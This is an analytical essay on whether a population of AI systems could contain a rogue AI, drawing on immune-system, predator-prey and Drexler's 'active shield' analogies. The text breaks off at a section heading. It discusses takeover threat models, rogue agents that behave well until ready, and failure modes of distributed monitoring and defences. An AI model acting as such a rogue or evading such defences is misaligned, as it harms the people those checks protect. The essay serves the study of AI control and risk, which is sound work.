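# Immune systems and ecological checks as models for containing a rogue AI

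## The argument that many AIs can contain a rogue one

Some researchers and commentators argue that a world with many AI systems could contain a dangerous one without central control, much as a body contains an infection or an ecosystem keeps one species from crowding out the others. An older view is that the first AI to pull far enough ahead will take control of everything. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) calls the older view monotheism, because it ends with a single all-powerful AI, and the alternative polytheism, a long period with large numbers of AIs of roughly equal power. Under monotheism, everything depends on the values of one system, which its builders get one attempt to set, whereas under polytheism a bad system is one among many, and what matters is whether the others can deal with it.

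A rogue agent is an AI system that pursues a harmful course its operators did not authorise and that others would want to stop. It need not have a settled plan of conquest. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of agents built on large language models, defines a "rogue state" by conduct alone, as proposing or carrying out a prohibited action. An agent can enter that state and recover from it within one session without any change to the underlying model. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses more serious cases, in which a system acts in the world with no human checking its actions and could do catastrophic harm.

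The host is whatever a defence exists to protect, which may be a body, an ecosystem, a computer network or human society. In a distributed defence, many agents detect and respond to threats locally, with no single authority directing them. Defenders and host have a common fate when the defenders survive or reproduce only if the host does.

With those terms in place, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

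1. There will be many AI systems.
2. Most of them will have reason to stop a rogue agent.
3. Together they can detect it and outmatch it.
4. So the world does not need a central controller.

Millidge thinks a world with many AIs is more likely than a world with one, mainly because the leading developers are close together and self-improvement probably brings diminishing returns, though he calls the whole exercise speculative. Suppose each of 100 AI systems has a 1 per cent chance of going rogue. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one goes rogue is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, but more than ninety others will almost certainly remain sound. If the systems are copies of one model with a shared flaw, the chance that any goes rogue is only 1 per cent, but then all 100 do, and no defenders remain. The argument therefore requires many independent systems, not just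 many running copies. Independence also has a drawback. The blogger xuenay (2016) pointed out that the more AI projects there are, the more likely containment is to fail in at least one of them.

Most AIs might oppose a rogue either because they are aligned, meaning that they hold aims their makers would endorse, or because opposing it serves their own interests. Millidge's argument from alignment requires a "sufficiently high proportion" of aligned systems, but he gives no figure. According to the project page *AI Immune System (AIS)*, members of an AI society share an interest in social stability and self-preservation whatever their individual goals. Millidge makes a related argument from multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, where the leading player can beat any one rival but not several at once, so the others ally against the leader. He concedes that such alliances work better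 in games than they did in history, because game players communicate instantly and mostly play only to win.

Self-interest is a stronger basis for the coalition in one respect, because it does not require alignment to be solved first. But it gives the coalition no reason to care what happens to people during the fight. As xuenay objected, it is not clear why humans would play the AIs against each other rather than end up in the crossfire.

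A population of well-behaved AIs may also behave badly as a group. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe. The proof uses pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but form an unsafe system once they can send each other messages. It doesn't show how often safe agents combine badly in practice.

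The premise that the other AIs can outmatch a rogue depends on the balance between offence and defence. Millidge writes that if offence has a large advantage, a single misaligned AI can do immense damage and perhaps take over. If defence has the advantage, or the two are about equal, the aligned majority can contain a rogue and eventually shut it down. He compares rogue AIs to criminals and sociopaths, who are a real fraction of the human population but do not dominate it.

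I think that comparison supports containment better than it supports the conclusion about central control, because human societies have police and courts. Baldi and Segerie, who compare the safety of AI with the safety of natural intelligence, list the layers that keep dangerous humans in check: innate empathy, parents' example, explicit principles, law, people watching one another, and finally enforcement by police and armies. Many of these layers are distributed, but the police and armies used as a last resort are centrally controlled.

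### Three models from nature

The argument takes most of its imagery and some of its evidence from three natural systems. In an immune system, billions of cells find and destroy invaders without any cell directing them, and proponents take this to show that detection and response can work without central control. When a prey species multiplies, its predators have more to eat and multiply too, which proponents take to show that growth can create its own check. Ecological resilience is the amount of disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it shifts into a different state, and proponents take it to show that a varied community can admit a troublesome member and keep functioning. Unlike an immune system, which defends a body, predators eat their prey without defending anything.

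The immune comparison is currently the most common. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) wants the United States to build a "digital immune system", and the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa and the novelist David Brin each want AIs to hold one another in check. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) applies the comparison to engineering, using an epidemic model in which agents are susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* uses the language of ecology to describe an ecosystem of AI services that automates research and much else without anyone building a single superintelligence. An older, related idea comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In a passage that Luke Muehlhauser reproduced on his website, LeCun reassured worried readers that engineers already build machines with superhuman ability in narrow domains such as chess.

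In the 1980s, Eric Drexler proposed an immune system for the biosphere to defend against self-replicating machines. The computer scientist Bill Joy later objected that such a defence would itself be dangerous. More recently, Bengio accepted in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI systems could help defend against rogue ones, but he would not rely on that defence alone.

Bengio also supplies a way to see how much hangs on the argument. He asks readers for four probabilities: that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford (A); that, given A, someone will instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic (B); that, given A, someone will make one autonomous and dangerously misaligned (C); and that, if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us (D). The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

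P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

According to the containment argument, P(D) is high, or would be once enough defensive AIs existed. If, for illustration, P(A) is 1 and P(B) and P(C) are each one half, the risk is 7.5 per cent when defences work nine times in ten, and 0.75 per cent when they work ninety-nine times in a hundred. An analogy with nature that shows only that defences often work is not precise enough to distinguish between these two cases.

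### What an argument from analogy needs

An analogy can suggest an idea or support a conclusion. An engineer who borrows a mechanism from immunology and then tests it in software only needs the analogy to suggest an idea. But someone who expects AIs to contain a rogue one because bodies contain infections is using the analogy as support, and that requires an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such an argument: a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. The premises don't guarantee the conclusion, and their support for it can range from strong to almost none.

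The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in arguments from analogy. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between source and target. Vertical relations hold within each of them, and the important ones are causal. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The resemblances were real, but he had not shown that they made the Earth habitable. For such an argument to work, the cause of success in the source must also be present in the target, however many other resemblances there are.

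Two cases from medicine show the difference. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds similar in structure to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect that pharmacologists had previously seen only with morphine. He thought it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The analogy held because the two drugs act on the same receptors.

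The antibody TGN1412, by contrast, gave no warning of danger in safety tests on macaque monkeys. In March 2006, all six volunteers who received it in the first human trial suffered a cytokine storm, a life-threatening flood of the immune system's signalling molecules. The antibody stimulates immune cells through a surface molecule called CD28, and researchers later traced the difference to one type of T cell, the CD4+ effector memory cell. Macaques resemble people in many ways, but their cells of this type lack the CD28 that human ones carry, so the drug could not stimulate them.

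The immune analogy can hold even though AI systems are not made of cells. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal schema governs reasoning by analogy, so each analogy has to be judged on the facts of its case.

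### Six questions for every case

The premises indicate which facts matter. The following questions concern possible causes of a defence's success, except the last, which concerns what success means.

1. Do the defenders share the host's fate? Immune cells die when the body dies, and natural selection has favoured bodies whose cells defend them. An AI system might keep running after great harm to people. The shared interest that *AI Immune System (AIS)* relies on is an interest in the stability of AI society, which protects human society only if the two stand or fall together.

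2. Can they recognise the threat? A defence that waits for a prohibited action will miss a rogue agent that behaves well until it is ready. A rogue may also be a copy of the very systems that are looking for it, with nothing foreign about it except its behaviour.

3. Do they respond faster than it grows? If a rogue's copies double every *d* hours and the defence takes *t* hours to react, one copy has become 2^(t/d) by the time the response begins. With a delay of a day, doubling every twelve hours gives four copies, and doubling every hour gives nearly 17 million. Baldi and Segerie count rapid and exact copying among the limits of their own parallel between natural and artificial intelligence.

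4. Can they outmatch it? Bengio agrees that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help against a rogue. The case that worries him most is an algorithmic discovery that lifts one system far above the rest. Millidge states the condition for such a breakaway: the time in which the leader's capability doubles must be much shorter than its lead over the nearest competitor. With a lead of thirteen weeks, a doubling time of thirteen weeks leaves the leader twice as capable when the competitor starts the same climb. A doubling time of one week leaves it about 8,000 times as capable. Millidge leans towards the slow case because training a successor takes three to six months, but he allows that an AI might learn new skills without retraining.

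5. What stops them harming the host? Defenders strong enough to beat a rogue are strong enough to do damage of their own. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* raises the possibility that they would have to be "unencumbered enough" to fight at superhuman speed, and that defeating the rogue would therefore mean racing to hand power to other AIs. Even *Agent-Native Immune System*, which is a proposal for such a defence, treats alignment as its foundation. If that is right, distributed defence cannot substitute for making the individual systems safe.

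6. What losses count as success? A species can survive the death of most of its members. If it loses nine-tenths of them and the survivors double in number each generation, it is back to its old size within four generations, and an ecologist may fairly call the population resilient. The same proportional loss among humans would kill more than seven billion people. Bengio calls the survival of humanity "a low bar" for judging a technology, and those who expect AIs to contain a rogue usually promise much more than survival: they promise that humanity escapes catastrophe. A natural defence can have an excellent record of preserving species and still fall far short of that.

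## Drexler's immune system for the biosphere and Joy's objection

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) set out an early and detailed plan for a worldwide artificial immune system, which concerned molecule-sized machines. Drexler expected engineers to build assemblers, programmable devices that could make almost anything, including more assemblers, by putting atoms together one by one. He feared that such machines might multiply in the open. Tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People in the field came to call this the grey goo problem.

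Drexler thought accidents fairly easy to avoid. Designers could give a replicator spare copies of its instructions, have it repair errors, and make it stop working before damage built up, so that it could not evolve. Theft and deliberate misuse worried him more, because designers would face intelligent opponents. To buy time, he proposed limited assemblers, which make only what their builders programmed them to make, and sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that burn their contents if anyone breaks in. He didn't expect either to work forever. He thought only totalitarian policing could indefinitely stop others from developing the technology independently, and he considered such policing about as dangerous as the threat it was meant to prevent.

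### How the shields were to work

Drexler's lasting remedy was the active shield, an automated defence that fights dangerous replicators instead of just walling them out. He imagined "nanomachines that act somewhat like the white blood cells of the human immune system". He offered no design because nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields accurately. He did explain the steps for another kind of shield, a defence in space against nuclear missiles. The system would sense what looked like a thousand launches, assess them as an attempted first strike, and act by trying to destroy the missiles. If it fired only at massive flights of missiles, its owners could not use it to attack anyone or to blockade space.

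That safeguard is hard to carry over to replicators. A thousand missiles rising together are hard to mistake for something harmless, but a dangerous replicator starts as one microscopic object among countless harmless ones. A shield that waited for a massive outbreak would act too late to prevent it. To catch outbreaks early, the shield has to act on weaker evidence, which tends to raise its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags.

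Drexler wanted engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems to develop the shields by pitting them against threats in a long series of tiny battles inside sealed laboratories. Promising shields would then go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space.

Drexler based his confidence that defence could win on examples from nature and human institutions. Cells resist viruses, bodies resist bacteria, and societies resist criminals and invaders. Molecular defences still work after a billion years of this arms race, though he granted that failures had been common too. He attributed the successes to the advantages of fighting on home ground, where a defender has prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. An immune system that recognises a germ, for example, can mobilise a whole body against it. From such cases he also inferred that AI systems could control other AI systems,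 which was a brief version of today's containment argument, made some forty years earlier.

### Why a leading force had to come first

Drexler doubted that a balance of power would be stable. In the past, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance. With fast replicators or advanced AI, he wrote, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". A machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would double 86 times in a day, turning one copy into nearly 8 × 10^25. Perfect equality would not help much either, because one side could remove the other's threat by striking first, as when two gunmen face each other with weapons drawn.

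Drexler's plan began with a leading force, the cooperating democracies, which would reach the technology first and hold a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. If the outcome of an arms race looked doubtful, he expected them to use that advantage to stop opponents from catching up. Automated engineering, running a million times faster than human engineers, could put a million years of design work into the shields in one year. After that, an attacker would have only the resources it could gather in secret inside protected territory.

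The individual machines might have worked without a commander, but the conditions they needed to succeed depended on one coalition's dominance. Drexler acknowledged that this would concentrate more power than ever before in history, and he wanted checks, balances and public scrutiny to restrain it. Because he saw rough equality between rivals as the danger, his plan gives little support to the claim that many roughly equal AIs can do without a central controller.

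Later writers tried to remove the dominant power from the scheme. *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler started, recasts the idea as "multipolar active shields". Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, offer a range of decentralised options instead of a single strategy. They open with James Madison's remark that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself, a second requirement that also applies to any shield.

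### Joy's objection

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Drexler's book in the 1980s and found it reassuring, because it made incredible progress look possible and perhaps inevitable. He also saw dangers in the technology, but physicists later convinced him that it might not work, or at least not soon. In 1999 a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he reread the book and found some of its safeguards naive.

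Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired*, wrote of the shield that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". In an autoimmune failure, a defence damages its own host, which here is all life on Earth. Joy extended the objection to shields against robotics and genetic engineering. He argued that nobody could build them in time and that the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

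Joy also doubted that any shield would stop enough attackers. He quoted Arthur C. Clarke, who said of the American missile defence programme of the 1980s that local defences might let through only a few per cent of the missiles, but that a national umbrella was nonsense. Leakage matters even more when the attacker reproduces, because the shield has to keep killing replicators faster than they multiply. If it destroys 99 per cent of a population once and then pauses, the survivors need fewer than seven doublings to recover, which takes less than two hours at 1,000 seconds per doubling.

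Joy concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, or limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were the American decision to give up biological weapons and the later treaties banning biological and chemical weapons.

Joy's sentence about autoimmunity has a footnote citing David Forrest's 1989 paper on regulating nanotechnology. The passage Joy quotes is about strict liability, the legal rule that makes a developer pay for any harm regardless of fault, and is no evidence that a shield would attack what it protects. Forrest preferred government regulation to liability because no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should ever develop the technology. He favoured the shield, and planned to relax many of the regulations once it was in place.

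Forrest proposed that manufacturers follow standard designs, and that a shield might treat a violation of those standards as one reason to suppress a machine, or even a research effort. This is a form of self/non-self discrimination, which means distinguishing what belongs to the host from what does not. The shield might attack a harmless machine because its design was unusual, or miss a dangerous one that imitated a standard design.

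### Answers to Joy

Drexler answered the case for relinquishment fourteen years before Joy made it. He argued that ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, so there is no natural point for a ban to begin. Inspectors can look for reactors but not for microscopic machines or software, and a ban that held only in the democracies would give the lead to someone else. Forrest added that so many fields contribute to nanotechnology that a ban would have to cover a large fraction of science.

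Joy conceded much of this. He accepted that verification would need inspections on an unprecedented scale and would cut into privacy and trade secrets, but he thought the problem difficult rather than unsolvable. His best precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention on biological weapons and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it. Still, the difficulty of a ban does not make a shield safe. A writer for Nanotechnology Now who called active shields "seemingly suicidal" admitted to being troubled by the lack of a viable alternative.

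The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had set off Joy's worries, replied that computer viruses replicate too, and that defensive software has mostly kept them in check. Joy had already argued in his article that runaway replication in a computer network at worst disables machines or brings down the network, whereas with the newer technologies it carries a much greater risk, that of substantial damage in the physical world. Antivirus programs have themselves disabled healthy computers at times, but the owners could repair them afterwards. Since nobody can replace the biosphere, tolerable losses among computers are weak evidence that a similar defense would be safe there.

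John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote about technology and society, objected that Joy had followed the technology and left out the people around it. Laws, markets and public opposition shape what engineers build, and would shape shields too. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that only extends a technical trend, but it helps less once a fast attack has begun. Forrest wanted the shield automated because an attack might unfold in minutes or seconds, too quickly for people to respond. People would be just as slow to stop a shield that had made a mistake.

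### How much time a defence would have

In the month that Joy's article appeared, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere. He began with unrestricted growth:

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the starting mass, M(t) the mass after time t, and τ the replication time. The smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms. The carbon in all living things would be enough to build about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of replicators. Growing from one replicator to that mass takes about 76 replication times. At 100 seconds each, which Freitas treats as more reasonable than his extreme case of one second, that is 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

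Because the replicators would multiply exponentially, most of the damage would come near the end. By the same formula, only about 23 minutes would be left once they weighed a million tonnes.

Physical limits slow runaway replicators. Replicators that drift on the wind at ten metres a second need about a month to cover the Earth from one release site. An attacker who seeded ten thousand evenly spaced sites could cut that to six hours, so distance protects better against an accident than against a deliberate attack. Scarce elements can also slow copying, and a design that needs a lot of sulphur might take up to 41 times as long to copy itself.

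Heat is a more general constraint. Freitas assumes that the chemistry releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram. Converting the biosphere in two hours would then release heat at roughly ninety times the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. Replicators would need about 20 months to convert it while warming the planet by only about 4°C, which he puts near the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements. Faster replicators would cause more warming and be detected sooner.

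Freitas concludes that every scenario he examined permits early detection and an effective response. This requires vigilant monitoring and people ready to act, so most of the defence has to exist before the attack. It also requires a signal that the attacker cannot suppress. A rogue AI running on computers already used for similar programs need not give off any comparable signal, so Freitas's conclusion does not apply to it.

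### How large the risk of autoimmunity is

Joy's phrase "nothing could prevent" is too strong if it means that a shield must eventually attack its host. Bodies restrain their own immune cells in several ways, and most people never develop a serious autoimmune disease. Drexler's precautions against mutation, which Joy does not discuss, would also make a sound shield less likely to become harmful.

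Those precautions don't remove errors that were in the design from the start. Drexler's contests could even encourage such errors, since a shield that attacks anything suspicious will do well unless the judges also count the harm it does to bystanders. A very fine-grained shield would also have so many machines that rare errors would be common. Forrest described such a shield as one with several defensive machines in every cubic micron of matter. Even one per cubic micron of living matter alone would mean about 5 × 10^30 machines. If each had a one in 10^20 chance of malfunctioning in a year, some 50 billion would malfunction annually. Isolated faults might do little harm, so the danger is a fault that spreads or that every machine shares. Forrest's coarser alternative needs fewer machines, but it lets outbreaks do more local damage before the shield stops them.

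A shield lowers the total risk to the biosphere when r is less than roughly p × e, where p is the chance that replicators destroy the biosphere if there is no shield, e is the share of that risk which the shield removes, and r is the chance that the shield itself destroys the biosphere. If p is 10 per cent and e is 90 per cent, r must stay below about 9 per cent. Joy claims that the side effects would be at least as dangerous as the threat, which amounts to saying that r is at least as large as p. If so, the shield would not lower the total risk. But he gives no estimate of r, and the possibility of autoimmunity shows only that r is above zero.

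Joy's objection still has some force. With r at 5 per cent, the shield passes the test but leaves about a 6 per cent chance of losing everything. Natural selection tuned the restraints on immune cells across an enormous number of bodies, many of which died when the restraints failed. There is only one biosphere, so nobody could use the lessons from a shield that destroyed it to build a better one. Drexler's trials in space might provide some of the missing experience, but they would reveal only faults that appear before the trials end.

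## How the vertebrate immune system works without a commander

White blood cells already do much of what Drexler wanted from a shield. They find threats the body has never encountered, multiply enough to overwhelm them, and mostly leave healthy tissue alone. *Principles of Security* (Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2013), written for a US Navy study group, describes a system with "no single central focus of control", in which each cell matters but the body can generally function without any one of them.

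### The course of one infection

When a cut lets a hundred bacteria past the skin, immune cells in the tissue underneath can detect them using receptors for molecules that many microbes share and animals lack, such as components of the bacterial outer membrane. People inherit these receptors ready-made, so this part of the defence, called innate immunity, begins to respond within minutes. The cells release signalling molecules that make nearby blood vessels leaky and attract neutrophils, short-lived cells that swallow bacteria. An adult makes about 100 billion neutrophils a day, and the first reach the cut within hours.

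Many infections end there. When one doesn't, adaptive immunity has to join in, which takes a few days according to *Immune tolerance* (2025), the scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in medicine. Dendritic cells swallow some of the bacteria, cut their proteins into fragments and carry the fragments to the nearest lymph node. There they display the fragments on their surface, held by molecules called MHC, to the T cells passing through the node. This step is called antigen presentation.

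Each T cell has its own receptor and responds only to a fragment that fits it. The genome has no room for a separate gene for every receptor, so each developing cell makes one by joining gene segments at random. The most common kind of receptor has two chains. The segment counts in the Nobel Prize background allow 54 × 61 combinations for one chain and about 67 × 2 × 14 for the other, or roughly six million pairs. Random trimming and insertion at the joints raises the theoretical total above 10^15. A person has less than a thousandth that many T cells, so each body holds only a sample of the possible receptors.

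Most of these cells never meet a fragment that fits. When one does, it divides, and its descendants inherit its receptor. The Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed this mechanism, clonal selection, in 1957. It explains how a body can respond to a new pathogen without any part of it analyzing the pathogen, because the cells that multiply are those that happen to match.

Killer T cells destroy infected cells, which matters most against viruses. Helper T cells activate other immune cells, including B cells, which release their receptors into the blood as antibodies. The antibodies stick to the pathogen, block it and mark it for other cells to swallow. As B cells multiply, their receptor genes mutate, and the cells that bind more tightly are more likely to survive, so the antibodies improve over several weeks. Once the pathogen is gone, more than 90% of the expanded T cells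 die. The rest remain as memory cells, sometimes for decades.

### The race between pathogen and clone

In mice infected with LCMV, a virus that immunologists have studied closely, the killer T cells that match one viral fragment grow from perhaps a hundred or two to about ten million in eight days. A simple formula gives the time a clone needs:

T = L + d × log₂(N / C₀)

Here L is the delay before the first division, d the time per division, C₀ the starting number of matching cells and N the number needed. With a two-day delay, a division every eight hours and 100 starting cells, a clone reaches ten million cells in about seven and a half days.

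A hundred bacteria that doubled every hour would become 1.7 billion after one day, before the clone had started dividing. The outcome therefore depends on how much innate immunity slows them. The table assumes that the infection starts with 100 pathogens, and that memory from an earlier infection leaves 500,000 matching cells, which start dividing after one day.

| Case | Time for the clone to reach ten million | Pathogens by then |
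|---|---|---|
| First infection, pathogen doubles every 12 hours | 7.5 days | 3.4 million |
| First infection, pathogen doubles every 6 hours | 7.5 days | 120 billion |
| Second infection, pathogen doubles every 12 hours | 2.4 days | 3,000 |

The figures are only illustrative. Real pathogens run short of room and food, and the clone starts killing long before it reaches full size. But the model shows why the slow, precise response can't work alone. If AI systems had to learn to recognise a new rogue agent before they could fight it, a cruder defence that works on unfamiliar rogues would have to hold it back in the meantime.

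### How the body restrains its own cells

Because the receptors are random, some fit the body's own proteins. Tolerance is the set of mechanisms that stop a defence from attacking its host, and much of it depends on what the immune system encounters early in life. In 1953 Peter Medawar and his colleagues injected mouse foetuses of one inbred strain with cells from a second strain. After birth the mice rejected skin grafts from a third strain but accepted grafts from the second, because early exposure had led their immune systems to treat its tissue as self.

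T cells are tested mainly in the thymus, an organ behind the breastbone where they mature. A gene called AIRE makes certain thymus cells produce proteins otherwise found only in particular tissues. Developing T cells that bind strongly to any of these proteins die, and the others leave to patrol the body. Computer scientists later copied this deletion step in an algorithm called negative selection.

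The thymus complicates the claim that the immune system works without central control. Nothing directs the cells during an infection, but T cells must first pass through this one organ, which eliminates the most dangerous ones. When Jacques Miller removed the thymus from newborn mice, they developed severe immune deficiency. By analogy, AI systems meant to police one another may need to pass a common test before release.

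Some self-reactive cells get through anyway, but a T cell normally needs two signals before it attacks. The first comes from a fragment that fits its receptor, and the second from molecules on the presenting cell that bind to CD28 on the T cell. In 1987 Mark Jenkins and Ron Schwartz showed that a T cell that receives only the first signal becomes unresponsive. Dendritic cells supply the second signal mostly after they detect microbes or damage, so a T cell that meets a harmless protein in healthy tissue usually shuts down.

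The third safeguard took the longest to establish. In 1969 two Japanese researchers removed the thymus from three-day-old mice, and the mice developed autoimmune disease, even though losing T cells might have been expected to weaken their immune systems. Shimon Sakaguchi suspected that the operation had removed cells that restrain other T cells. Few colleagues were receptive, because an earlier theory of "suppressor" T cells had collapsed when the gene region supposed to explain them turned out not to exist.

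In 1995 Sakaguchi identified regulatory T cells by two surface proteins, CD4 and CD25. He took immune cells from healthy mice, removed those with CD25, and injected the rest into mice that had no thymus. The recipients developed inflammation of the thyroid, stomach, pancreas and joints. Recipients that also received the missing cells soon enough stayed healthy. Regulatory T cells release calming signals, act on other cells by direct contact, and take up a growth factor that other T cells need. They also help wind down the response after an infection.

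The clearest evidence of the importance of regulatory T cells came from a strain of mice called scurfy, which appeared by chance in an American laboratory in the 1940s. As the Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) describes, affected males had flaking skin and a hugely enlarged spleen, and died within weeks as their own T cells destroyed their organs. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell narrowed the cause to a region of about 20 genes on the X chromosome and found it in the last one they examined. Two extra DNA letters had disabled the gene, which they named Foxp3. When they bred working copies of the gene into scurfy mice, the males stayed well.

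Mutations in the human version of the gene cause IPEX syndrome, an autoimmune disease that kills young boys unless they receive a stem cell transplant. Sakaguchi and others then showed that the gene controls the development of regulatory T cells, and he, Brunkow and Ramsdell shared the 2025 Nobel Prize. A system without a commander can therefore still have a single point of failure. The immune system can survive the loss of huge numbers of individual cells, but two extra DNA letters out of some 170 million on one chromosome are enough to make it attack its host.

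### The danger model

The view that immunity rests on self/non-self discrimination fits all this, but it doesn't easily explain why the immune system tolerates so much that is foreign. People carry trillions of foreign bacteria in the gut and eat foreign proteins every day. A mother carries a foetus for nine months, though half its genes come from a father whose tissue she would reject as a graft. Many vaccines made from a purified foreign protein also don't provoke a strong response unless the manufacturer adds an irritant.

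In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds to damage instead of foreignness. Billions of cells die in an orderly way every day and release little of their contents. When a cell bursts instead, it spills molecules such as DNA and uric acid, which activate nearby dendritic cells, and these supply the T cells' second signal. On this account, the body tolerates gut bacteria because they ordinarily do no harm, and the vaccine's irritant works by causing some damage.

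Matzinger and her colleagues backed the idea with an experiment on newborn mice in 1996. They gave newborn females male dendritic cells, which carry a protein foreign to females and can supply the second signal. The mice became immune to the protein instead of tolerant, although immunologists had long taken Medawar's result to mean that newborns learn to tolerate whatever they meet. The outcome therefore depended on how the mice met the protein as well as on their age.

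Transplants are harder to explain with the danger model. Damage from surgery could account for the rejection of a fresh graft, but a healed graft should be safe. In 2000 Adam Bingaman and colleagues tested this by grafting tissue into mice that had no T cells or B cells, letting it heal for weeks, and then supplying T cells. The mice still rejected it vigorously. Some hidden damage may have remained, but counting it makes "danger" so broad that the model is difficult to test. Innate immune cells have receptors for both microbial molecules and the debris of injured cells, so each account probably describes part of what happens.

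The disagreement matters for containing rogue AIs because a rogue could be a copy of the AIs guarding against it. A detector that looks for damage could find such a copy, but one that looks for foreignness could not. A damage detector would also leave harmless newcomers alone. However, it can respond only after some harm has happened. A body can survive losing the cells whose bursting raises the alarm, but the first damage from a rogue AI might not be small.

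### How often tolerance fails

The best figures on autoimmune disease come from *Incidence, prevalence, and co-occurrence of autoimmune disorders over time* (Conrad, Misra and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2023), which used the health records of 22,009,375 people in the UK to study 19 of the most common autoimmune diseases. Between 2000 and 2019, 978,872 of them received a first diagnosis. Together, the 19 diseases affected 10.2 per cent of the population (13.1 per cent of women and 7.4 per cent of men). Earlier estimates ranged from 3 to 9 per cent, according to the University of Oxford's *Autoimmune disorders found to affect around one in ten people* (2023).

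The true figure could be higher or lower than 10 per cent. Doctors know of more than 80 autoimmune diseases and the study covered only 19, but Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still debate whether some of those 19 are autoimmune at all. The figure measures the share of people harmed by their immune cells' wrong decisions, so it is not a false positive rate, which would count the wrong decisions themselves. Most of the diseases are incurable and need lifelong treatment.

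The average age at diagnosis was 54, when most people have already had their children, so natural selection may have had little chance to remove whatever causes the later cases. A species can flourish with an immune system that injures a tenth of its members, many of them late in life. But a one-in-ten chance that a defence would do lasting damage to human society would be a serious objection to building it.

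Autoimmune disease usually develops slowly, but the same cells can do damage quickly when a safeguard fails. In 2006, the antibody TGN1412, which had seemed safe in monkeys, caused a cytokine storm in its first human trial. *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm* explains that the antibody could activate T cells through CD28 without the usual signal from a matching fragment. Based on evidence from laboratory mice, its developers had expected mainly regulatory T cells to multiply and calm the immune system, which might have helped people with rheumatoid arthritis.

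The reactions began within minutes of the first infusion. All six volunteers were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, and at least four had failing organs. All survived, some with permanent injuries. In the animal tests, regulatory T cells had multiplied quickly enough to contain the activation, but in the volunteers other T cells responded too fast and too strongly.

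The monkeys in those tests had released low levels of cytokines, which *TGN1412* lists among the signs that should have prompted more caution. Researchers needed about six years to work out what had gone wrong. They had studied T cells for decades and tested the drug in two kinds of animal, but still misjudged which cells it would activate. Anyone who adjusts the restraints on a large population of AI defenders should expect similar surprises, especially if they test on a population that differs from the real one.

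### Why immune cells serve the body

A neutrophil that swallows bacteria usually dies within days, and most of the T cells that multiply to fight an infection die soon after it ends. Natural selection can favour these deaths because all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg and so share the same genome, apart from scattered mutations and the rearranged receptor genes of T and B cells. An immune cell has no descendants outside the body, so its genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm.

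In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the general condition under which a gene for helping a relative spreads: r × b > c, where r is their relatedness, b the relative's reproductive gain, and c the helper's reproductive loss. Between cells of one body r is very close to 1, so selection favors self-sacrifice whenever the body gains more than the cell loses. An immune cell loses almost nothing, because it could never found a new body anyway. Immune cells and their host share a common fate. The main exceptions are cancers, whose cells harm the body by multiplying and usually die with it.

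A population is a monoculture when its members are so alike that one weakness affects them all, as with copies of a single AI model. Immune cells are close to genetic copies of one another and share the same evolutionary stake in the body, but they avoid much of this problem because random assembly gives them different receptors for detecting threats.

Groups of AI systems tend to have either similar aims or varied ways of detecting problems, but not both. Copies of a single model may share blind spots as well as aims. Systems from rival companies are more likely to detect different things, but they have nothing comparable to a shared genome that ties them to one another or to the people they are supposed to protect.

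### The parliament of genes

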